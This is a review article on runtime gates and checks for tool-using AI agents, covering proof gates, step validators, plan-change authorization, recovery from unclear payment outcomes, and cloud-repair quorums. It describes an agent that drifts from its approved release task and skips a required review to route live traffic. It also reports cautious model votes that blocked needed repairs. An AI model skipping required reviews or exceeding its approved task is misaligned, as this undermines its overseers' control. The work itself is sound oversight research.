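Preconditions and postconditions help separate the causes of a failure. When a precondition fails, the action has not run, and the reviewer should look at the agent's request, the state it found or the condition itself. When a postcondition fails, the tool has not behaved as described. The action has already run, so the certificate can stop only the next step.

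The paper's pilot tested the pre-action check in an isolated file system with nine tools. The agent's model, GPT-5, refused more than 95 per cent of malicious instructions in a preliminary test, so the experimenters inserted 18 unsafe actions themselves. The Lean gate blocked 12 of them, and a list of forbidden patterns blocked five. The gate also blocked one harmless request to inspect a file outside the permitted area. For each of the gate's 13 blocks, the log contained the failed condition, the value that violated it, the expected value and the agent's proposal.

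The six actions that got through suggested possible gaps in the rules. Five were deletions within the task's limit of five. The other moved a recently changed file, and the task's rules for moving files set no minimum age. A reviewer can use this information to decide whether to tighten the rules. But the conditions are comparisons and look-ups, so an ordinary policy check could log the same four items. The pilot measured only what the log contained, so it doesn't show whether an agent recovered after a refusal or a reviewer found a fault faster.

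### Checking a plan one condition at a time

*State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa et al., 2026) tested agents that, before each step, state a condition that should be true after it. An agent planning a trip might set the condition that it has chosen a hotel in the first city, and then pick one. A validator checks the result against the condition. If the check fails, the agent tries another action for the same condition. After a set number of failures, it rewrites the rest of the plan but keeps the steps that the validator has accepted.

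Jeong and colleagues call these accepted steps certified, but the agent supplies no formal proof. The validator was ordinary Python code in the travel tests and mostly a language model in a text simulation of science experiments. The results therefore concern the value of checking each step, with or without proofs.

On the travel benchmark, the method produced a fully acceptable plan in 61.7 per cent of cases, compared with 15.0 per cent for the best other method using the same language model. A program removed every option that broke a constraint before the model chose, which probably explains much of the difference. When no option was left, the program reported which of its five filters had removed the last ones, and the agent could use this reason code when it tried again. Producing the code did not require a proof. Even with this code, success fell steadily as the number of replans rose,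 because sometimes no available option met the constraints.

Jeong and colleagues also estimated how much validation and replanning contribute. These are their scores for three of the five benchmarks:

| Version | Travel planning | Science experiments | Questions with linked facts (MuSiQue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 96.7 | 59.2 | 51.9 |
| Without validation | 75.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 |
| Without replanning | 74.7 | 27.5 | 36.6 |

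The scores in the last two rows were calculated from the recorded runs, without running the agents again. The "without validation" score is the original score multiplied by the share of steps that passed at the first attempt. The "without replanning" score is the original score multiplied by the share of the plan that the agent had completed when it first ran out of attempts. An agent that got stuck at step 12 of 20 would keep 60 per cent of its score.

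This assumes the agent would otherwise have acted the same way. Jeong and colleagues think the true losses would be larger, because unchecked errors cause further errors. The losses could also be smaller, because an agent without a validator may notice some mistakes itself. The table supports the claim that both parts matter, but the effect sizes are uncertain.

The accepted steps also show how far a failed run got. Failed travel plans had completed 44 per cent of their steps on average, and most got stuck on the hotel or the journey home. On MuSiQue, where each question requires the agent to link two to four facts, failed runs had established 60 to 64 per cent of the facts. About 76 per cent of these failures occurred because the search engine had not found the necessary text, so a developer can work on the search engine rather than the planner.

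A run can get stuck several steps after the mistake that caused the problem. For example, an agent may find no affordable journey home because it chose an expensive hotel three steps earlier. The travel version could not go back and change an accepted step, so it would keep looking for a cheaper journey. On MuSiQue, by contrast, some runs passed every check and still ended with a wrong answer, because the validator's verdict on the finished task matched the correct answer in only 60 per cent of cases.

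The natural baseline for fault localization is to have a person or a language model find the step that went wrong in an ordinary log of the same failed runs. Jeong and colleagues did not compare against this baseline, so their results do not show how much easier the accepted steps make it to find the fault.

### When the agent changes its plan

An agent that replans after a failure may drift from the approved task. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a failed software release. The agent is allowed to select an unreviewed version and to direct live traffic to it, but it must record a review before directing the traffic. After a setback, the agent adopts the new goal of getting the live service to respond, and it skips the review. A gate that checks each call in isolation permits both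 the selection and the traffic change.

In Zhu and Wang's scheme, the agent needs permission for the change of plan itself. It submits a witness, which is structured evidence that every sequence of actions under the new plan stays within the approved task, avoids forbidden states and drops no outstanding duty. A separate checker examines the witness. If it does not allow the change, it gives one of three answers, and each calls for a different response:

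| Answer | Cause | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The checker has found a violation | Change the plan |
| Indeterminate | The checker cannot decide the case | Simplify the plan or ask a person |
| Reauthorize | The policy, the facts or the plan have changed since the agent made the witness | Submit new evidence |

An agent can't tell from a failed proof alone whether its plan is unsafe or is safe but unproven, so it might abandon a good plan or keep trying to prove a bad one safe.

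Each witness records the versions of the policy, facts and plan it depends on. If the shop adopts version 13 of its refund policy while the support agent waits for a supervisor, the system can identify which witnesses are out of date. It suspends the agent's work until the checker has approved a new witness. The checker goes through the whole path again, from the current step up to the approved task. The retained witness shows what needs rechecking, but the recheck may be no faster than a fresh policy check.

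For a single refund, a gate that applies the current policy just before it pays doesn't need such a record. The witness is more useful in a long task, because the checker can reject a bad plan before the agent is partway through it. In the release example, the checker rejects the new goal before any live traffic moves.

Zhu and Wang tested 48 pairs of cases, each with one harmless plan and one that had drifted from the task. Their system completed all 48 harmless plans and let no forbidden state occur in the other 48. They also tested a strong alternative that had access to the full sequence of past and planned actions. It blocked every forbidden sequence it could represent but let through 11 cases that broke rules on resources, up-to-date facts or the merging of parallel subtasks. It did not receive the information needed to detect these violations, so the difference may come from better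 facts at the gate, as in the security experiments. The experiment does not isolate the value of the witness.

### When the payment service does not answer

Sometimes the gate permits an action and the agent then cannot tell whether it happened. Suppose the support agent sends the 180-euro refund and the payment service does not reply. The service may never have received the request, may have paid, or may be about to pay. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, study what an agent can safely do next. The answer depends on what the service guarantees:

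- The service may recognize repeated requests by an idempotency key, an identifier that makes it carry out a request only once. While the key is valid, the agent can safely send the refund again.
- Without a key, the agent can ask the service for the order's payments. A record of the refund settles the question. An empty answer does not, because the first request may still be on its way.
- If the service guarantees that it carries out or drops every request within ten minutes, the agent can wait that long and ask again. If the service's records are up to date and still show no payment, the agent can send a new request.
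- If the service guarantees none of this, the agent should hand the case to a person.

The system keeps a list of all situations that fit the evidence and permits an action only if it is safe in all of them. It certifies completion only if the goal has been met in all of these situations and no outstanding request can undo it. A refund may therefore have gone out before the system can certify that it is complete. The agent should then report the outcome as unknown and keep gathering evidence. A less careful agent might pay again or report success. The system derives the certificate from the evidence, so the agent does not have to supply a proof.

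In one test, language models chose the recovery steps for 58 pairs of runs. In one run of each pair, the model saw the evidence, and in the other it also received a planner's advice on the next step. The advice raised the number of certified completions from 9 to 30 and reduced the number of proposed actions from 399 to 272. No run added a violation. Both conditions used the same safety check and certificate, so the benefit came from the advice.

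A simpler source of advice might have worked too. When programs chose the steps without a language model, the planner and three simpler methods each completed 28 of 37 cases. Zhu and colleagues say their comparison does not separate the effect of the planner's search from the effect of simple rule-based advice. They also gave the system a complete list of possible outcomes and delays for every request, which a shop would rarely have for an outside payment service.

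### Nineteen repairs that never ran

The clearest example of both the benefit and the drawback of checkable proofs is a pilot in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026). Five language models diagnosed faults in cloud systems and proposed repairs. For example, if a main database stops responding because it has crashed, a standby copy should take over. But if a network fault has only made the main database unreachable, the switch would leave two databases accepting changes at the same time. The gate therefore requires proofs, based on signed measurements from independent sources, that the repair is needed and safe.

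The pilot covered 40 incidents, of which 19 needed a repair. The gate authorized no unsafe actions, whereas three occurred when the models debated and voted. But the gate authorized none of the 19 repairs either. The models requested further measurements 549 times, and the system carried out none of them.

He and Yu then examined the 140 proofs, out of 284, that the gate had rejected:

| Reason for the rejection | Proofs |
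|---|---|
| The proof was valid, but cautious models had voted to wait or to measure more | 95 |
| The proof linked the wrong measurements or premises | 33 |
| The proof had the wrong format | 12 |

The fault was in the gate's design, which made accepting a proof depend on the vote about the action. He and Yu could establish this because a program can check a stored proof separately from the decision it was meant to support. When they replayed the models' saved answers with this link removed, the gate accepted 239 of the 284 proofs, allowed 5 of the 19 repairs, and still allowed no unsafe actions. In the other 14 cases, the models had left out proofs that the available measurements supported. When a program supplied the missing proofs as well, all 19 repairs went ahead.

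A well-chosen reason code might have exposed the same fault. If the gate had recorded "proof valid, vote against action" 95 times, somebody would soon have questioned the design. The proofs added assurance that the 95 arguments were valid under the system's rules. The drawback was that every fault that needed a repair went unrepaired during the pilot.

A later version of the system provides the most direct test of whether telling an agent what is missing helps. He and Yu ran 12 new incidents 20 times each. Four needed a repair, so there were 80 chances to make one. The gate allowed 60 repairs and blocked the other 20 because the model had left out a necessary proof. Error messages about format could not have helped, because the proofs the model sent were well formed.

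He and Yu tried two remedies. In three further runs of the set, the gate's feedback to the model identified which type of proof was missing, and all 12 repairs went ahead. They also replayed the original 20 runs with a routine of about 70 lines added to the gate to derive the missing proofs, and all 80 repairs went ahead. The feedback worked as supporters of carried proofs would expect, but the gate could also supply the missing proofs without going back to the agent.

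In another test, He and Yu added irrelevant rules to the system. With 80 or more of them, the gate's routine ran out of its allotted steps in all eight configurations. An outside program that searched only for the relevant proofs succeeded in all eight, and the gate checked its proofs in less than a millisecond. That program was not a language model, so it is unclear how often an agent would find such proofs.

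Both remedies also let an unsafe action run. One of the 12 incidents contained a deliberately faulty rule that made the action appear justified. In the original 20 runs, the model hesitated to apply the rule, and the action never ran. When the gate completed the proofs, the action ran in all 20 replays. When the gate instead reported what was missing to the model, the action ran all three times. He and Yu therefore leave automatic completion off by default.
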